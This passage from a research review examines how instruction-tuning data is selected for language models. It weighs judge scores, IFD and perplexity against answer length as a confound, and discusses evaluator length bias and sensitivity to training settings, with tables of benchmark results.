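Chen and colleagues tested DEITA on OpenHermes itself. With 50,000 examples and Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 47.1, against 44.3 for random choice, and led on both conversation tests and tests with fixed answers. This is the most direct sign that a judge's preferences might succeed where Xia and colleagues' signals failed. On Tülu 3, DEITA led random choice by about a point with Llama and 0.8 with Qwen, but trailed by 0.8 with Mistral. The loss with Mistral came from HumanEval, where the model solved 12 percent of the problems, against 42 percent with random choice. Each comparison used a single random draw, so leads of a point may be due to chance. DEITA also adds its own rule for diversity, which could account for part of its success.

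Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, showed that a strong judge can process pools of this size. They had Llama-3.3-70B label every example in Tülu 3 and in SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million, and got usable labels for at least 97 percent. They tested selection on only a tenth of each pool, keeping about 80,000 examples with excellent requests and highly rated answers. Llama-3.1-8B performed better overall when trained on these examples than on the tenth of Tülu 3, but worse than when trained on the tenth of SmolTalk.

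Training on the selected examples clearly made the model worse at programming. The comparison lacks the right baseline, a random 80,000 examples from the two tenths combined, so the mixed result could reflect the difference between the two collections as much as the judge's grades.

Guha and colleagues compared random choice with a judge that graded the questions. They built training sets of 31,600 examples, using DeepSeek-R1 to write the answers. For programming, keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest worked best, with results about 6 percent above random choice. For mathematics, the best filter kept questions to which a language model wrote long answers, with a gain of about 4 percent. None of the many ways they tried of checking answers and removing bad ones improved results significantly. When a strong model has written all the answers, a judge may therefore be more useful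 for finding hard questions than for catching mistakes.

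## Response length as a rival explanation

Filtering by IFD, tag counts or DEITA's quality scores tends to select long answers or long conversations. Counting an answer's tokens requires neither a judge nor a scoring model. If a filter that only counts tokens works as well as these filters, much of their success may be due to length.

### Choosing the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest answers. This model won 46.3 percent and lost 28.3 percent of GPT-4's comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked pairs. The team also compared the longest answers with random and short ones from three pools, using Google's PaLM-2 to evaluate the winning scores.

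| Pool | Longest against random, winning score | Longest against shortest, winning score | MT-Bench, longest | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.62 | 1.97 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 1.78 |
| WizardLM | 1.09 | 1.92 | 4.27 | 4.03 | 2.34 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 4.18 | 4.06 | 1.46 |

On MT-Bench, models trained on the longest answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen ones, while models trained on the shortest scored 1.7 to 2.6 points lower. Avoiding very short answers may therefore matter more than collecting very long ones.

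Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared selecting data by response length with selecting it by ChatGPT's grades and with choosing a diverse set from 100 clusters. The target model was again Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 compared the answers. The standard error of each winning score is about 0.03.

| Pool and budget | Diverse against random | ChatGPT's grades against random | Longest against random | Longest against ChatGPT's grades |
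|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 6% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Length beat the judge in every row, though only narrowly on WizardLM.

ChatGPT's success at filtering Alpaca can't have come from picking the longest answers. Zhao and colleagues found that it had given most of the 1,000 longest answers a grade of 3.5, one point below the threshold that Chen and colleagues used. Few of these answers were also among the 1,000 with the highest grades, and both selections beat random ones in most of Shen's comparisons.

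### Whether evaluators reward length itself

These results depend on evaluators, which may prefer a longer answer even when its content is no better. The strength of that preference varies with the model and with how researchers measure it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 evaluators on MT-Bench and found almost no bias towards length; the highest value was 0.010. The paper cautions that it used only one prompt and one way of measuring differences in length.

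*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested models on pairs of answers, one of which contained extra filler. A Llama model and two others clearly preferred the padded answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the short answer was an incomplete copy of the long one, every model chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. The experiments on selecting training data by length used older evaluators, whose preferences may have differed.

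Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out this bias by comparing answers of similar length. In one test, they prevented the model trained on the full pool and the one trained on ChatGPT's choices from ending an answer before the 150th token. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred the long-answer model. This is weak evidence, because a model that has finished its answer and must keep writing will probably ramble.

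A second test used Mistral-7B and controlled length through the prompt. The full-pool model wrote a set number of paragraphs and averaged 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the long-answer model. In the comparison with ChatGPT's choices, the researchers also told the long-answer model to use as few words as possible, which brought the averages to 143 and 158 tokens. The long-answer model won both comparisons. The prompts could have made some answers less natural, but in the second comparison they affected both models.

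The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 also don't fit a simple preference for length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against GPT-4 Turbo after training on 1,000 pairs.

| Pool and target model | Longest answers | ChatGPT's highest grades | Length of the first model's answers relative to the second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 2.69 | 2.4 times |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-13B | 4.80 | 4.87 | 2.0 times |
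| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 7.13 | 4.91 | 1.9 times |
| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 4.09 | 4.32 | 1.6 times |

Only Mistral gained clearly from the longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 3.16 to 6.00 percent even though its own answers became slightly shorter. Something besides length, such as structure or style, evidently raised the win rate.

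On one test set, the long-answer model won 151 comparisons against the full-pool model and lost 65. Shen checked for the bias by reading 50 of the wins. In four, GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen takes this 8 percent error rate as a sign that the evaluation is reliable. But in 33 others, both answers met the request about equally well, and the winner's only advantage was its detail. If about two-thirds of the 151 wins were counted as ties, roughly 51 would remain, fewer than the 65 losses. The model's lead therefore depends on whether the extra detail is useful. Shen thought it was in all 33 cases, but a user who wanted a quick answer might disagree.

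Shen also told GPT-4 to ignore length and removed "level of details" from its criteria. The new verdicts agreed with the earlier ones 94 percent of the time, so the wording of the prompt made little difference. But an evaluator told to ignore length may still be influenced by it.

Human votes are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues told voters to ignore length and an engaging tone, and collected 425 votes on 100 requests. The long-answer model won 71 percent against the full-pool model. The vote didn't include a model trained on random pairs or on ChatGPT's choices, so it can't show that people prefer selection by length to selection by a judge.

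### When judge and evaluator share a taste

If a judge and an evaluator from the same developer shared preferences, GPT-4, the evaluator in Shen's experiment, should have favoured the models trained on answers chosen by ChatGPT, the judge. It instead favoured the models trained on the longest answers, perhaps because its prompt mentioned detail and ChatGPT's did not. Such a difference in prompts could lead two models to rate answers differently even if they shared preferences.

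A shared bias toward longer answers is a more serious concern for DEITA, whose quality scorer learned from ChatGPT to give elaborate answers higher scores. On DEITA's weaker pool, selecting data by answer length did almost exactly as well as selecting by the quality score, as measured by GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench. On the stronger pool, it did only somewhat worse. The scorer may therefore have measured little besides length on the weaker pool, or at least little else that raised GPT-4's scores.

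Using an evaluator from another company only partly solves the problem. PaLM-2's judgments of the long-answer models agreed with GPT-4's, so the result isn't due to a bias specific to OpenAI's models. But both evaluators could have a bias toward detail that is common among language models.

### Tests with checkable answers

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid this problem. Shen tested the Alpaca models on seven of them, including MMLU, BBH and GSM8K. The model trained on the longest answers averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for random choice, 48.1 for ChatGPT's grades and 46.2 for the full pool. It beat random choice on all seven, with the largest gain on BBH (41.3 against 35.2). The untuned model scored 39.6 on BBH, so most of that gain came from avoiding the harm done by training on random pairs.

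In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training Llama-2-7B on either the longest answers or ChatGPT's choices raised its average score by about a point over the untuned model. Selecting by length had a large lead over selecting with ChatGPT in direct comparisons, but almost none in these tests.

Xia and colleagues tried length on the two large pools where other signals had failed. They clustered each pool and chose examples by token length within each cluster, with the number chosen proportional to the cluster's size.

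| Pool and target model | Chosen by length | Random, worst to best draw | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 56.23 | 51.64–54.01 | 57.17 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 55.51 | 52.79–54.35 | 54.58 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.20 | 57.04–59.26 | 59.73 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.58 | 58.52–59.55 | 61.65 |

With Llama3, selecting data by length beat every random draw on both pools. With Qwen2, it matched random choice on OpenHermes and did worse than four of the five random draws on WildChat. Xia and colleagues conclude that long texts help weaker base models most, though two models are too few to establish this.

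Nearly two-thirds of Llama3's gain on OpenHermes came from the two IFEval scores. A program checks the answers, but the test can still favour models that write at length, because some requests include a minimum word count.

In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested length, IFD and perplexity in four fields, each with its own pool of 10,000 examples. They kept 20 percent of the programming pool and 10 percent of each of the others. For conversation, the table gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for answer length. The other columns are averages over benchmarks with checkable answers.

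| Selection | Conversation | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 8.15 | 27.05 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random | 5.44 | 25.80 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Longest answers | 11.04 | 18.78 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| Highest IFD | 10.75 | 21.99 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 12.08 | 25.31 | 38.29 | 39.4 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.20 | 27.04 | 49.81 | 40.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 9.72 | 22.83 | 50.50 | 39.7 |

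Training on the longest answers doubled the win rate in conversation, even after adjusting for length. In mathematics and medicine, it did seven to eight points worse than training on randomly chosen ones, so longer answers aren't generally better training data.

Like selection by length, both versions of IFD did well in conversation and worse than random choice in mathematics and medicine. This supports the idea that length accounts for part of IFD's success. Length can't explain all of IFD's behaviour, because the longest answers beat random choice in programming, while both versions of IFD did worse than random choice there. Low perplexity is a clearer exception, since it beat random choice in mathematics and medicine, where selection by length failed.

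Length matters less when comparing whole datasets. Harada and colleagues found that the trained models' improvement correlated only modestly with a dataset's average length, and more strongly with low perplexity. In their experiments, LIMA improved models less than an equal number of random pairs from Alpaca did, although LIMA's answers are much longer.

### The ratio of answer to request

Most of these experiments compare equal numbers of examples, so the long-answer set contains more text. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, kept the total number of tokens equal instead. They compared four measures:

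- Length is the number of tokens in the request and answer together.
- Response ratio is the number of answer tokens divided by the number of request tokens.
- Semantic density is high when the answer consists of rare words. A token that occurs f times in the pool's answers has a weight of 1/(1 + log(f + 1)), and the measure averages these weights.
- Alignment is the similarity between the embeddings of the request and the answer.

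For each measure, they sorted the examples by score and split them into three bins with about the same number of tokens in each. They then trained a separate model on each bin for three epochs. They did this with two target models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two pools (FLAN and Natural Instructions, another collection of language-processing tasks), for a total of 48 runs.

They tested each model 12 times during training in two ways. They measured its perplexity on held-out examples, here to evaluate the trained model rather than to select data. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 score 100 of the model's answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length.

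Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its highest bin gave clearly lower perplexity than the other two, and that bin's evaluator scores were towards the upper end for all four combinations of model and pool. The evaluator scores are weaker evidence because the bins' confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Alignment also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did best. Necula and colleagues therefore sorted the pool by other measures and checked where the examples with the highest response ratios fell.

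| Measure and pool | Lowest bin | Middle bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, Natural Instructions | 18.9% | 32.4% | 48.7% |
| Alignment, FLAN | 30.9% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Length, Natural Instructions | 68.8% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| Length, FLAN | 85.5% | 9.9% | 4.5% |

In both pools, the alignment bin with the most high-ratio examples also produced the best model. Alignment might therefore have seemed useful only because it correlated with response ratio.

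Necula and colleagues tested this with a cross-ablation of 24 more runs. They removed the examples with the highest response ratios, sorted the rest by alignment and trained on three new bins. They then removed the examples with the highest alignment instead and sorted the rest by response ratio. With Qwen on FLAN, after the first removal, the highest alignment bin did best instead of the middle one. The second removal barely changed the results for response ratio. They conclude that response ratio is the more fundamental of the two.

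The comparison isn't quite even, because removing the highest alignment bin on FLAN left most of the high-ratio examples in place. That bin held only a fifth of them, and removing the middle bin, which held almost half, would have been a harder test. Alignment also seems to have some value of its own, since the highest alignment bin did best once the high-ratio examples were removed.

The experiment gives little support to choosing the longest examples, because most high-ratio examples are short overall, as the table shows. Their median answer has 9 tokens in Natural Instructions and 24.5 in FLAN, compared with 1 and 3 in the other bins. A typical high-ratio request asks for a positive restaurant review, while a low-ratio one supplies the review and asks whether it is positive. The result may therefore mean only that a model learns little about writing answers from one-word labels.

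Bins with the same number of tokens can also give a model different amounts to learn from, because they can contain different numbers of answer tokens. If the medians for FLAN are typical, answers make up 36 percent of the tokens in the high-ratio bin (24.5 of 68.5) but only 2.6 percent in the others (3 of 116.5). For the same total, the high-ratio bin then has about 14 times as many answer tokens, which very likely makes some difference.

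Necula and colleagues used a single random seed and a tenth of each pool, and they studied only the early stage of tuning. Their measures didn't include response perplexity, IFD or a judge's grades, so the cross-ablation doesn't show whether response ratio explains the success of those signals. They also didn't train on a random selection with the same number of tokens.

### Correcting a score for length

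A more direct test is to remove the influence of length and see what remains of the signal. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* for a filter that keeps the reasoning with the highest average log-probability, or equivalently the lowest perplexity. They found that the filter favoured solutions written in long steps.

The cause is the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions. In one 8-token step, the first token had a log-probability of −6.69 and the average was −2.15. In a 67-token step, the first token's log-probability was −5.48, but the average was only −0.41. Without the first tokens, the averages are about −1.51 and −0.33, so the gap shrinks by about a third.

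Wang and colleagues tested two corrections. One leaves out the first tokens, and the other uses a regression to subtract the effect of how common they are. The corrections raised average accuracy by about 6 and 9 percent over the best earlier filter of this kind. Here the score's bias toward length was hiding useful information. Similar corrections for IFD and judges' grades would show how much of their value remains after accounting for length.

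### Training settings can reverse a comparison

In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) repeated the comparison between LIMA and the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers. They tried all 16 combinations of two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs. GPT-4o compared the trained models on three test sets. With Llama-2-7B, some settings favoured the Alpaca answers and others favoured LIMA, so a researcher who tried only one setting could have reported either result.

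Training settings can matter more than the data. On 180 requests, a LIMA model trained with one setting beat one trained with another by 146 wins to 27, a winning score of 1.66. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the longest Alpaca answers beat one trained on random Alpaca answers by about as much.

Many researchers train on 1,000 pairs for only three epochs, which updates the model's weights about 23 times at a common batch size of 128. Moon and colleagues got their best results with 15 epochs, and under their best settings the longest Alpaca answers beat LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. The experiment by Moon and colleagues is still a reason to distrust small leads from a single setting. They suggest tuning the settings for each dataset before comparing datasets.

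### More training signal or a more detailed style

Zhao and colleagues argue that long answers give a model more to learn and are harder to memorise. In their experiments, training loss fell more slowly on the longest answers than on random or short ones. This fits their argument, but the loss would also fall slowly on garbled answers.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Training on all of Alpaca provides more text than training on its 1,000 longest answers, because it adds about 51,000 others. But in Shen's experiment, which used the same training settings for both, the model trained on the longest 1,000 had a winning score of 1.45 against the model trained on the full pool. A model trained on only the 1,000 shortest scored 0.15. The shorter answers evidently made the model worse in GPT-4's comparisons, probably by teaching it to answer briefly.

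Shen's seven benchmarks and Xia and colleagues' results with Llama3 are evidence that evaluators' taste isn't the only cause, since taste alone would bring no gain from choosing long answers on tests with checkable answers. Su and colleagues' experiments suggest that long answers don't simply carry more useful training signal either, because they should then help in most fields, yet they did serious harm in mathematics and medicine. The results fit better with the explanation that long answers mainly teach a detailed style. Both people and evaluators often like this style in conversation, but it doesn't make a model better at answering medical questions correctly.

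Two experiments would separate these explanations better. One would compare training on long answers with training on short answers, keeping the total number of answer tokens the same, to test whether the amount of training signal matters. The other would have a judge choose among pairs with answers of similar length, and compare its choices with random ones from the same group. Any advantage for the judge's choices would have to come from something other than length.
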